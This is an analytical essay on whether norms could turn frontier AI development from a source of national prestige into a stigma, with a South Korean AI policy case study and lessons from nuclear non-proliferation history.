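# Whether norms could turn frontier AI development from a prestige marker into a stigma

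## What do prestige, stigma and taboo mean between states?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, do this work. Many governments want a share in it, partly for money and military strength and partly because having its own advanced models makes a country look modern. But a growing number of researchers and campaigners think some of the work is reckless. They worry most about superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks, and some want the race to build it to become shameful, as making nerve gas is now. Political scientists have studied reversals of this kind for decades, mostly involving weapons and human rights, and they use words like prestige, stigma and taboo more strictly than people do in everyday speech.

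### Standing in the eyes of others

Prestige is standing that others grant for having or doing something they admire. Barnhart (2022), in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, says it depends on beliefs about other people's beliefs. For a country's engineers to bring it prestige, each government has to think that the others admire them too. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* describes three levels. A country has quality if it is accomplished, reputation if others think it is, and prestige if, roughly, each of the others thinks that the rest think so. A country can therefore have prestige it hasn't earned, or get none for a remarkable achievement it keeps secret.

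This explains why states seeking prestige pursue feats that are rare, conspicuous and easy for a layperson to grasp. Barnhart's main case is Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The Soviet team had put it together in a month, and it was crude, a simple radio transmitter with a battery that lasted three weeks. President Eisenhower saw no additional threat in it. But anyone with a radio could listen to it, and everyone knew that everyone else could. Kennedy later complained to his advisers that the United States was ahead scientifically but nobody believed it. His example was a particle accelerator at Stanford, supposedly the best in the world, whose name he couldn't remember. He chose to go to the Moon instead, and at its height the space effort took more than 4% of the federal budget.

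Prestige requires the admiration of others, unlike power, and differs from status, which is a matter of rank. The three still reinforce one another. O'Neill, in *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige*, argues that a party with prestige gains perceived power in its group, which gives even a government that doesn't care about being admired a reason to want prestige.

An act can lose prestige because its audience's values change, even if the act itself stays the same. In the 1890s Britain and France competed for African territory because a continent-spanning empire marked out a power of the first rank. After 1945, as Barnhart notes, empire stopped being an acceptable symbol of greatness. Prestige can also fade because too many countries have the same thing. Hardly anyone now admires a state for having a national airline, though no state is ashamed of having one. If frontier AI merely became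 common, it would likewise lose prestige without becoming stigmatized, so the two outcomes need separate evidence.

Stigma is a discrediting mark that lowers an actor's standing in the eyes of an audience it cares about. The Greek word referred to a sign cut or burned into the skin. Its modern use in social science goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1963 wrote about people whose disability, illness or past conduct spoiled how others saw them. For Goffman a stigma was an attribute that is deeply discrediting and that clashes with what others expect of a person of that type. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, carried the idea over to states, with four components borrowed from later sociologists:

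- others attach a label to the actor;
- they link the label to a stereotype;
- they draw a line between "us" and "them";
- the actor loses status and suffers discrimination.

The last component matters most. Adler-Nissen doesn't count labelling alone as full stigmatisation, so an index that ranks countries by perceived corruption doesn't qualify, even though it can affect how much aid they get. Her example of the whole sequence is Germany after the Second World War. The Allies treated Germans as pariahs and at first forbade their own soldiers to mix with them. Until June 1945, the ban included speaking with children. Germany also had no real foreign and defence policy for a long time, partly by its own choice.

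Adler-Nissen calls the states that try to impose a stigma the "audience of normals" and notes that they can fail. A stigma takes hold most easily when the target state shares the standard behind it and accepts its accusers' moral authority. Very powerful states may feel able to ignore the stigma, and others deny the charge or take pride in it.

Different audiences can also judge the same act differently. A government that tests a nuclear bomb may disgrace itself abroad and win votes at home. Whether frontier AI is prestigious or shameful therefore depends on who is judging it.

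### Norms and taboos

A stigma normally rests on a norm, a shared standard of what is right or proper for actors of a given kind. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) stress the moral part of this definition in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the standard account of how norms spread between states. A rule about which side of the road to drive on lacks this moral part, so few people think less of a country that drives on the other side. A norm has the form "good people don't do X", so people disapprove of those who break it. They praise those who keep it, until the norm is old enough that keeping it draws no reaction. Norms can also be bad, as were those that supported slavery and imperial rule, even though the people who upheld them thought them proper.

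A taboo is a special kind of norm, a strong prohibition tied to danger with a clear line that people hardly consider crossing. This definition draws on Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), which is about the belief that no state may be the first to use nuclear weapons. The clear line matters because it leaves nothing to negotiate. Most norms are weaker. People break them, argue about exceptions and lose some reputation as a result, so stigma affects behavior well before an act becomes unthinkable.

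Norms can exist without a treaty. Sweijs and Romansky's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024) distinguishes social norms, which are shared understandings of what is appropriate, from legal norms, which are written into law. A campaign to make an activity disreputable tries to establish a social norm first, though its organizers may seek a law later.

### How a norm spreads

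Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. Different people drive each stage, for different reasons.

Norms emerge because people, groups or states, known as norm entrepreneurs, work to establish them. The classic case is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs rely on persuasion at this stage, and much of it consists of renaming things people had taken as natural so that they start to look wrong. They also need an organisation to speak from, and they often have to misbehave by the standards of their day, as the suffragettes did when they broke windows and refused to pay taxes.

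A norm leaves the first stage if it reaches a tipping point, where a critical mass of states has adopted it. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have signed up. It also depends on which states adopt the norm. Some are critical because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them (a ban on landmines needs countries that make landmines), and others because they carry moral weight. Writing the norm into rules and institutions also helps, since this settles what counts as a violation and lets governments coordinate their disapproval.

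Women's suffrage is the clearest example of this pattern. Twenty states had adopted it by 1930, eighty-two years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, and all did so under strong pressure from a movement at home. Some forty-eight more followed over the next twenty years, including countries where nobody was pressing for it.

Finnemore and Sikkink give three motives for governments to adopt a norm in the cascade stage even when their own citizens aren't demanding it. Approval from abroad makes a government look more legitimate to its own people, states want to belong, and leaders like to think well of themselves. All three motives concern standing, and Finnemore and Sikkink expect the states least sure of their international reputation to embrace new norms most eagerly. They also cite research suggesting that developing states may buy high-tech weapons more for status than for fighting.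 The same insecurity could therefore lead a country to renounce a technology or to acquire it, depending on what other states admire at the time.

In the last stage, people stop arguing about the norm. Professional training and habit sustain it, and conforming becomes nearly automatic. For example, few people today debate whether armies should spare medics.

The model has weak points, some of which Finnemore and Sikkink admit. Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement, for example, failed even though it shared many of its organisers with the campaigns for suffrage and against slavery. Nobody has a good theory of why or when tipping happens, and the one-third figure is a pattern observed in a small number of cases, most of them successes. Sweijs and Romansky describe the process as non-linear. Petrova, who studied the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, goes further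 and argues that a norm can take off partly because great powers oppose it.

Some think a norm's content affects its chances of success, and that bans do best when the harm is to the bodies of innocent people and the chain from cause to harm is short. The political scientist Richard Price disagrees. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that never attracted such a prohibition, so history and politics must explain the difference. If Price is right, campaigners can't rely on a technology's horror alone to establish a norm against it.

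### What the norm forbids, and to whom

"A stigma on AI" could mean several things. Sweijs and Romansky, writing about military AI, want norms to cover the entire chain from production through proliferation and deployment to employment in battle. For frontier AI at least five targets are possible:

- *Use.* A use norm condemns putting a technology to some purpose, and leaves owning it alone.
- *Possession.* A possession norm condemns having it at all.
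- *Development.* A development norm condemns building it, perhaps including the research that leads up to it.
- *Racing.* Here the offence is speeding up AI development to beat a rival while accepting risks one would otherwise refuse. A slow and careful developer of the same system does nothing wrong.
- *Superintelligence.* A norm could single out this one product and leave the rest of frontier AI respectable.

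A strong norm against using a technology may do nothing to reduce the prestige of owning it, as with nuclear weapons. Tannenwald points out that the taboo covers first use, while the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to hold the weapons for the time being and prepare to use them. The Institute for Advanced Study essay finds this as strange as a society that abhors cannibalism but keeps manufacturing large cauldrons. It argues that a single clear line supports both attitudes. An explosion is either nuclear or it isn't, so everyone can see which states have become nuclear powers and what limit a war must not cross.

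It also matters who is meant to feel the shame. Most of the theory concerns governments, although Finnemore and Sikkink note that environmental campaigners have targeted companies directly, for instance over McDonald's clamshell containers. In frontier AI, at least four groups could be shamed, each with its own audience. Governments look to other governments and voters, companies to customers and staff, investors to their clients, and researchers to colleagues, friends and the standards of their profession. A charge that shames an engineer may therefore have no effect on a finance ministry. But a profession that looked down on the work could constrain even a state that felt no embarrassment, because the state needs people willing to do it.

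### How to tell whether a stigma exists

Norms can't be observed directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of them in what governments say, especially in their excuses. When the United States explained why it had to keep landmines in Korea, it gave evidence of a norm against them, because without one it would have had nothing to explain. Whether a government boasts about a weapon or pleads special circumstances can therefore suggest whether the weapon carries prestige or stigma.

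Concealment and denial can also be evidence of stigma. According to a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Goffman observed that stigmatised people often try to hide the mark or ask forgiveness for it. States sometimes break a norm and present the breach as compliance. But secrecy alone is weak evidence, because armies hide their plans and companies hide their methods for reasons unrelated to shame. It is stronger evidence when an actor hides something it would once have advertised. A state's claim to follow a norm is also weak evidence by itself. Sweijs and Romansky use the term "norm signalling" for states that adhere to a norm for show, to gain credit without changing their behaviour.

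Losses are harder to fake. If a stigma is real, partners should withdraw and recruits should turn down jobs they would otherwise have taken, which is the status loss in Adler-Nissen's definition. The strongest evidence is an actor giving up something it wanted and could have had. Even this can have other explanations, since a recruit may have had a better offer and a partner may only have feared the regulator.

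The fact that no state does something is therefore weak evidence of a norm against it. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but fear of retaliation or a lack of worthwhile targets could also explain that. Tannenwald reports that traditional realists, who explain state behaviour by power and interest, tend to see the taboo as largely indistinguishable from prudence. She begins her reply by defining the taboo as the belief about non-use, which may or may not help to explain the non-use itself. Equating the norm with the behaviour assumes that the norm explains it. Nor does one violation show that a norm has disappeared, since the reaction to the violation may show that states still hold the norm.

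Tannenwald therefore looks for evidence in discourse, institutions and policy changes, including decision-makers' private moral concerns. For frontier AI, the equivalent evidence would be a developer that has the money, chips and motive to build a system but holds back, and says in private that building it would be wrong or that others would never forgive it. The second reason is enough for a stigma, because a stigma can restrain people who don't share the belief behind it. A country that has no frontier model because it can't afford one isn't evidence either way.

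## Why do governments treat frontier AI as a mark of national standing?

Governments boast about AI. In November 2025 South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, asked parliament for 10.1 trillion won, more than three times the previous year's sum, to make his country one of the world's "top three AI powerhouses". Donald Trump insists that the United States is leading China and everyone else. India, France and the United Arab Emirates back their own models. Much of this is called sovereign AI, which aims to put AI models, data and computing power under national control.

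The effect of stigmatizing frontier AI depends on how much of governments' enthusiasm for it is about standing. Stigma can make the technology less appealing to a government that wants it for the admiration it brings, but it does much less to deter one that fears depending on a foreign supplier.

### South Korea's two programmes

South Korea is a useful case because its government publicly changed its aim in little more than a year. President Lee's budget speech, which The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2025) gives in full, has plenty of symbolism. He placed AI in a line of great national projects, after President Park Chung-hee's highways for industrialisation and President Kim Dae-jung's information highway. He warned that a country one day late to AI would fall a generation behind. But he also talked about growth, defence and "national survival", and most of the spending looks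 practical: 2.6 trillion won to bring AI into industry, daily life and public services, and 7.5 trillion to train people and build infrastructure. He used the words "national pride" only once, when arguing that Korea shouldn't rely on others for its defence.

The Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, which the government launched in June 2025, is the part of the effort most directly about standing. Korean companies compete to build large general-purpose models, and officials cut teams in rounds and give the winners computing chips and other support. The goal was to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's top systems, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. In December the science ministry made becoming a top-three AI power its highest priority for 2026 and promised a model of global top-10 calibre in the second half of that year. At the ministry's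 briefing, Lee asked whether the goal was AI that everyone could benefit from or "sovereign AI itself". Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, answered that Korea would develop an independent model and then build public services on it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents Work Plan to Presidential Office* (2025).

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic's Claude Mythos model convinced Korean officials that the gap with the frontier was widening. The ministry consulted about ten experts from major AI companies, who reportedly agreed that Korea needed investment on an entirely different scale. In September it proposed a second programme, worth 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), to build a model on a par with the world's best. The first programme would continue. On 2 December the National Assembly passed the ministry's 2027 budget. The Korea Times'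 *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) puts AI spending in that budget at 9.4 trillion won, the amount the ministry had requested with the new programme included.

### Telling a badge from a tool

One way to separate prestige from practical need is to look for spending that continues when a cheaper foreign or open model would do the same job. (The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run it.) A government that keeps spending in that case must be paying extra for something besides the job.

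The Korean contest came close to a natural test of this in January 2026, when the ministry eliminated the cloud division of the internet company Naver. Venture Square reports that Naver was among the four teams that passed on performance, but that the ministry rejected its model for lack of originality. Naver had used a vision encoder, the component that turns images into something a language model can process, with weights from Qwen, an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry's guidance required Korean teams to do everything from design to initial training themselves. Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reports that even a strong model didn't qualify as sovereign if it was modified from a foreign one. The Asia Business Daily adds that teams could use open-source parts only if they wiped the weights and retrained them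 on their own data. Naver protested that it had its own encoder and had barely used Alibaba's. The ministry replied that the explanation had come too late.

The ministry cared where the parts came from as well as how well they worked, but its reasons are less clear. Fear of being cut off explains the rule poorly, because Alibaba can't switch off weights that someone has already downloaded. It could stop publishing new ones, though, and foreign weights might contain flaws that are hard to find. The best practical reason is probably skill, since engineers who have trained every part of a model know how to do it again. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, defended the contest partly on these grounds, saying that a year earlier few Korean companies had been trying to build their own models. Still, a ministry that mainly wanted a useful product would have kept Naver in the contest.

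The second programme is meant to make Korea less dependent, yet over four-fifths of its money would go on American chips. Of the 4.7 trillion won, 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest is for training data, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). This counts only slightly against the government's stated reasons, because Korean companies can train a model, but Korea can't yet replace Nvidia's chips at that scale, though it is paying to develop its own.

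The wording of a target can also help. "Top three", "top 10" and "95% of the best" are all ranks. The public services in the ministry's plan, such as tax advice and crop price information, require a model that works well in Korean, and that model would be just as useful even if ten foreign ones were better. A government seeking prestige would want ranks because outsiders can easily see and compare them. Ryu credited the contest with helping a Korean model reach third place globally in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. But rank sometimes has practical value too, because exporters need to beat their competitors and a cyber defence that was good enough last year may fail against this year's attackers.

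A government's response when it can no longer reach its target is harder to interpret. Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports the doubts of Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University. He said companies and public bodies will probably use the new programme's model if it succeeds, and asked why the old project should continue "just to comply with the policy". Bae answered that the two serve different needs. He wants the older project to spread AI through industry and the public sector, and the new one to respond to cybersecurity threats and work on problems that humanity couldn't previously solve. Officials also worry about losing the skills and businesses built up over the past year. These explanations may be true, but governments keep many kinds of programmes going because cancelling them is embarrassing, and this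 kind of embarrassment has little to do with how other countries see Korea.

The evidence suggests that Korea's government does want national standing, but also has practical reasons that would probably justify much of the spending anyway. The rule against foreign weights is the best evidence that it wants standing, though even that rule can be reasonably defended on practical grounds.

### Having a model and leading the frontier

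A national model and a leading model bring a country different kinds of prestige. Any fairly rich country can train a competent model at home and use it in its own language, but only one or two countries can have a leading model at a time.

The distinction matters because the gravest dangers come from trying to be first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and from there to superintelligence. The first is losing, since at most one side can win. The second is war. A race would encourage states to automate military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, and would leave them unsure who was ahead. AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, so two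 rivals could both enter a crisis expecting to win. The third is that people lose control of the systems because competitors skimp on safety.

A country that reproduces what others built a year ago adds little to the third danger. It still creates some risk, because it buys more chips, may release weights that criminals can use, and gives the front-runners another competitor to worry about. But a Korean model that answers tax questions would not obviously contribute to the end of human control. If the stigma applied only to racing to superintelligence, governments could therefore stay out of the race and still take pride in their national models.

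Korea's experience is discouraging on this point. A project that aims for 95% of the best is designed to follow the leaders, but its target rises as they improve. When the leaders sped up, officials concluded that following them would take a frontier programme. They now describe its aim as "leading performance", according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* (2026). In his budget speech of November 2026, Lee asked for performance at the top of world levels and called the model a national strategic asset, as Al Bayan's *كوريا تضاعف إنفاقها على الذكاء الاصطناعي والرقائق* (2026) reports. It's hard to say how much of this is serious. Nam names leading Chinese open-source models as the ones to compete with, which is different from aiming to overtake the American companies. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, told Lee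 Gyu-lee that the government still had to explain what it meant to achieve. He pointed out that the first project had also set out to build what then counted as a frontier model.

### The language of a race

American officials openly aim to be first in AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning, and Trump says that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues cite these statements as evidence of a narrative that a race is already under way. Company leaders use the same language. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote of the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

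A cheaper substitute doesn't help here, because nobody can come first with someone else's model. Trump's slogan is about rank and names no prize beyond winning. But this language also has a material argument behind it. AI systems already do much of the engineering for new AI systems. If each generation speeds up work on the next, progress could become very fast, and a small lead could turn into a decisive military advantage. Some writers think the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world. Rendall and colleagues point out that the mere possibility is enough to set off a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself frighten the others into doing more. Two governments in that position would race even if neither cared about being admired.

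A government can try to lead in AI without racing. The promise to clear away regulation comes closer to racing than any slogan about winning, because it suggests the government is willing to take extra risks for speed.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they're right, the American government is describing a race that its main rival hasn't fully entered, and may start one by acting as though China had. Shame could also influence the United States, because the usual excuse for racing, that the other side is doing it, would be weaker.

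### Stories that make AI look inevitable

Sheila Jasanoff calls the wider stories behind such speeches sociotechnical imaginaries, meaning visions of a desirable future that a group shares, acts out in public and builds into its institutions, and that it expects science and technology to bring about. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises a 2022 comparison by Bareis and Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable, disruptive and necessary to society. They described it as both revolutionary and the next step in a long history of technical progress, and concluded that the state had to lead. They attached different politics, culture and economics to this story, and these differences led to different paths of development.

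The study predates Lee's speech about highways, but the speech fits the shared part almost exactly. Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that such stories lock governments in, because governments then have to show returns on their investments and keep their promises. This might explain Korea's two programmes better than prestige does, since a government that has promised a world-class model finds it hard to settle for a decent one, regardless of how others see it.

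Policy documents are better evidence of how governments want to present themselves than of what motivates them. But whatever the motive behind it, the sense that AI is inevitable makes it harder to stigmatize, because people rarely blame anyone for doing what was bound to happen. Campaigners therefore have to convince people that developing AI is a choice before they can attach a stigma to it.

Some admirers of frontier AI already honour the people who build it and try to shame its critics. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos, including one by the American investor Marc Andreessen. In his account, builders and entrepreneurs drive social progress, market success amounts to moral legitimacy, and optimism is close to a duty. He portrays people who urge caution as "Luddites" or "communists". One manifesto isn't evidence of how many people agree with him, and he doesn't speak for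 any government, but his case for unleashing the technology is close to the administration's talk of dismantling barriers.

### Is "prestige" an outsider's word?

A Korean official might fairly object that Americans call their own programme national security and Korea's vanity. Korean leaders most often cite ordinary interests. When asking for the 2027 budget, Lee said that bold investment in AI would raise the economy's potential for growth, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment* (2026). The Korea Herald reports that Bae has said Korea needs its own frontier model to avoid becoming subordinate to other nations while the United States and China compete. Subordination is a reasonable worry for a middle-sized country between two rivals that own most of the technology.

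Some accounts strengthen the objection because they barely need prestige to explain AI development. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, models AI development as a game in which each player does better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all held back. Players in such a game have reason to press ahead even if they don't care about prestige. Dasdan still gives reputation some role, since he lists reputational costs among eight respects in which AI is harder to restrain than the weapons that arms control has covered.

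The evidence of motive is also weaker for Korea than for Kennedy. Historians can say that Kennedy chose the Moon for prestige because they know what he told his advisers in private. The Korean record is mostly speeches and briefings, many of them meant to get a budget through parliament, where appeals to economic growth and to national prestige both help win support.

But some of what Lee says is clearly about being admired. In *Opening Remarks by President Lee Jae Myung at the Press Conference* (2026), which marked his first year in office, he said that the world was paying close attention to Korea. He called it "an exemplary nation" that other countries wanted to learn from and emulate, and no longer a small state at the mercy of great powers. He said it would be the first nation to integrate AI fully into industry and everyday life. These are claims about what foreigners think, which prestige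 depends on, although AI shared the list with arms exports, energy and land use. The slogan of the day, an "irreplaceable" Korea, also suggests leverage, which a country has over others that can't do without it, whether or not they admire it.

An official can want both, and even a hard-headed one has reason to, because prestige brings influence. These mixed motives still limit what shame could achieve. If campaigners persuaded the world that building frontier AI was disgraceful, Lee would lose a useful argument for his speeches, but Bae would still worry about depending on the United States or China.

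## Did building nuclear weapons go from a source of pride to a source of shame?

Governments have wanted nuclear weapons for protection from rivals, independence from allies, and standing, which are much the same reasons they now want frontier AI. When France first tested a bomb in 1960, its president saw it as proof that France was still a great power. In 1994 Ukraine's parliament voted to give up the arsenal it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and officials who favoured this said it would raise the country's standing. If nuclear weapons did go from a source of pride to a source of shame in those 34 years, that is the closest precedent for what campaigners want to happen to frontier AI. But it's disputed how far attitudes changed, and whether the change affected what governments did.

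### Weapons as flags and airlines

The usual explanation is that states build nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat they can't meet in another way. Sagan (1996) called this the security model in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* and described two others. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves people inside the state, such as scientists who want funding or politicians who want votes. In the norms model, governments build the bomb or refrain because of what it symbolises about the kind of state they run.

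The norms model comes from sociologists who noticed that organisations copy one another even when it serves no practical purpose. Malawi, Nepal and Myanmar all set up national airlines. Sagan thinks their leaders did so because they believed a modern state has one, not because it was a cost-effective way to move people. Some very poor states with hardly any scientists have official science boards. He argues that nuclear weapons can work the same way as flags, airlines and Olympic teams, which people believe a modern state needs. This differs slightly from wanting prestige, since a government may set up an airline only to avoid looking incomplete.

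Sagan argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 changed beliefs about what a modern state needs. In the 1960s a successful test brought a country into "the nuclear club". By the 1990s testing looked irresponsible, and countries gained respectability by belonging to the treaty. Sagan attributes this change to power as well as moral persuasion. The strongest states backed the treaty because they thought it served their interests, and he doubts it could have succeeded without them. But the norm later constrained them too. In January 1995 the Clinton administration stopped demanding a right to leave the planned test ban after ten years. Officials had become convinced that non-nuclear states saw the demand as illegitimate, and that it might endanger the permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

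### France and Ukraine

Sagan's main evidence is a comparison of two countries. He points out that the standard account of the French bomb doesn't fit the dates. In that account, the Soviet Union threatened France, and America's promise to defend Europe lost credibility once Soviet weapons could reach American cities. The Suez crisis of 1956, when American and Soviet pressure made France withdraw its forces from Egypt, then convinced France to build a bomb. But Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France had already started secret weapons research in December 1954, and the defence ministry funded a prototype the following May. It is also unclear how a bomb would have helped at Suez, because Britain had one and had to withdraw as well.

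Sagan's best argument compares France with other European countries. West Germany, Italy, Sweden and several others could also have built nuclear weapons. They faced a Soviet threat about as serious as France's and had no better reason to trust Washington, yet none built a bomb. Sagan concludes that France wanted one mainly as a symbol. A French plan of 1951 aimed to ensure that France would "still be an important country" in ten years. When a military strategist sent Charles de Gaulle a book on nuclear doctrine, de Gaulle replied that the only important question was whether France would remain France.

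De Gaulle, though, gave both prestige and security as reasons for the bomb. In 1959 he told President Eisenhower that the French, more than other peoples, would think less of their country if it had no part in running world affairs. The same year he asked him whether future American presidents would risk their own cities to keep Paris free. The norms model, in which a modern state needed a bomb as it needed an airline, also has trouble explaining why Italy and Sweden didn't build one. France had been a great power and was losing its empire, so it had a particular reason to want a new mark of rank.

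Ukraine became independent in 1991 with more than 4,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Public support for keeping an arsenal rose from 18% in May 1992 to as much as 45% in the summer of 1993, and some prominent scholars said that only nuclear weapons could protect the country from Russia. The last of the weapons nevertheless left in June 1996. Sagan thinks the treaty contributed to this in four ways:

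- In 1990, while still part of the Soviet Union, Ukraine had promised not to keep nuclear weapons, as a way of asserting its sovereignty. Anyone who later wanted to keep them had to argue for breaking an international commitment.
- The most recent states to have sought the bomb were North Korea, Iran and Iraq, so joining them would bring no prestige.
- Western governments threatened economic penalties, and the treaty made it easier for them to act together.
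- American money for dismantling the weapons looked like help in keeping a promise. Without the treaty it would have looked like a foreign power buying Ukraine's weapons.

The best sign of a norm is that even many of the more hawkish analysts said Ukraine should keep the arsenal only temporarily, until it found another source of security. Finnemore and Sikkink treat this kind of excuse as evidence of a norm, and it is very different from claiming that nuclear weapons make a country great.

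The two cases differ in more than their dates. Ukraine had inherited its weapons, was a new state in need of recognition, and had no lost rank to recover. The shift in meaning was also incomplete. Joining the nuclear states became disreputable, but the five states that the treaty let keep their weapons didn't become ashamed of them. Britain and France kept most of their arsenals after the Cold War partly for international status, according to the Institute for Advanced Study essay. Sagan thinks French leaders resisted ending nuclear tests in the mid-1990s partly because they still saw them as symbols of a great power.

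### Indian pride in 1974

Joining the nuclear powers could be popular at home. India, which had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974. Canada immediately ended its nuclear assistance to India. In June the Indian Institute of Public Opinion found that 91% of literate adults knew about the explosion, and that 90% of those who knew were "personally proud of this achievement". Support for Prime Minister Indira Gandhi rose by a third in the month after the test, although the institute attributed part of the increase to her handling of a railway strike.

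The polls left out everyone who couldn't read, and they came too soon to show whether the pride lasted. But they do show that domestic pride can survive foreign disapproval. The government called the device a "peaceful nuclear explosion", perhaps because it expected to have to excuse a weapon abroad, though most of the people polled needed no such excuse.

Sagan uses the Indian case to support his domestic politics model. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, ten years after China's first test, although it could probably have built a bomb by the late 1960s. Indira Gandhi decided to test with a few advisers and nuclear scientists, when her popularity was at a low point. The defence minister learned of the final decision about ten days before the explosion, and nobody had asked the armed forces how they would use such a weapon.

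### The case for security

Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, re-examines Sagan's cases and concludes that neither domestic politics nor norms can replace security as an explanation. Farago accepts that norms and domestic struggles matter, but argues that fear of attack influences how the struggles end and whether the norms hold. In India, for example, Gandhi's predecessor asked the superpowers for protection after China's nuclear test and told his chief scientist to shorten the time needed to build an explosive. China threatened to open a second front during India's war with Pakistan in 1965. Gandhi herself then failed to get satisfactory guarantees. Both accounts could be right if the threat from China explains why India wanted to be able to build a nuclear explosive and domestic politics explains why Gandhi tested one in 1974.

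Farago gives norms some credit for Ukraine's disarmament. Without the treaty, Ukraine might have seen a bomb as France once did. But its government also insisted on written security assurances before it disarmed, and many Ukrainians at the time didn't regard Russia as an enemy to deter with nuclear weapons. Following the norm therefore meant giving up something that many Ukrainians thought their country could do without. Russia's later invasion makes it harder to recommend the same choice to other countries.

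Iran is a harder test. Ayatollah Khomeini believed nuclear weapons were contrary to Islam, and after the 1979 revolution he cut back the programme he had inherited from the Shah. Iran revived it in 1984, during a war in which Iraq used chemical weapons without losing its foreign support. In 1988 Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, said that moral teachings "are not very effective when war reaches a serious position". This is good evidence that conviction can give way to fear, but weaker evidence about stigma, because both superpowers already treated Iran as a pariah and it had little reputation left to protect.

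Governments can also agree to limit weapons programmes that are a source of national pride. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in return for promised security guarantees and economic help, despite its pride in the programme and the military's opposition to a deal. The agreement later collapsed, and North Korea now has an estimated 45 weapons.

Farago's definition of security is so broad, however, that hardly any decision could count against the model. It covers both North Korea's fear of economic collapse and South Africa's decision to destroy its six bombs as apartheid ended, which Sagan attributes to the white government's fear of leaving them to the African National Congress. Sagan complains that scholars often start from a decision and work back to the threat that "must" have caused it, though one could infer pride or shame in the same way. He also concedes that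 security best explains the largest number of cases, so the remaining dispute is over how much norms add.

### Separating shame from penalties

Technical limits explain little of the restraint. Sagan cites an estimate that in the mid-1990s about thirty countries could have built nuclear weapons in a crash programme, but far fewer had done so.

Domestic coalitions explain more than military threats do. Argentina gave up its nuclear ambitions after losing the Falklands War to a nuclear power, although the defeat should have strengthened those ambitions. By then a civilian government had replaced the junta, with support from banks and exporters that wanted access to foreign markets. But Farago argues that the defeat helped bring down the junta, and that the change of government then eased tensions abroad. In either account, Argentina had become more interested in good relations with other countries,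 but the banks and exporters may have cared about trade and not about disgrace.

The same problem affects the cases of Ukraine, where disapproval came with economic threats, and South Korea. President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme in the 1970s because he doubted American protection, and the United States made him comply with non-proliferation rules by threatening to abandon South Korea.

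To show that shame had an independent effect, one would need a government that could build a bomb, felt threatened and expected no serious penalty, but still refused to build one. Its private records would also need to show officials worrying about disgrace. None of the cases that Sagan and Farago discuss meets all these conditions. Ukraine's case supports the more modest claim that a norm makes penalties easier to organise and compliance less humiliating.

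### South Korea considers the bomb again

South Korea is now a test of whether the norm still holds among American allies. The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026) reports an August 2026 Gallup Korea poll in which 65% wanted the country to have its own nuclear weapons and 30% were opposed. Most supporters of both main parties were in favour, as were 58% of those who didn't think North Korea might start a war. Some of them may want the bomb for prestige, but Gallup interprets the results as showing that many people regard it as a deterrent.

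The polls suggest fear matters a great deal. The East Asia Institute asks whether South Korea should have nuclear weapons "if the North Korean nuclear threat persists". Support fell from 69.6% in 2022 to 58.5% in 2023, after the United States promised closer cooperation on nuclear deterrence, and rose to 71.4% in 2024. It was 69.1% in July 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026). The Asan Institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2025* (2025) found a record 76.2% in favour.

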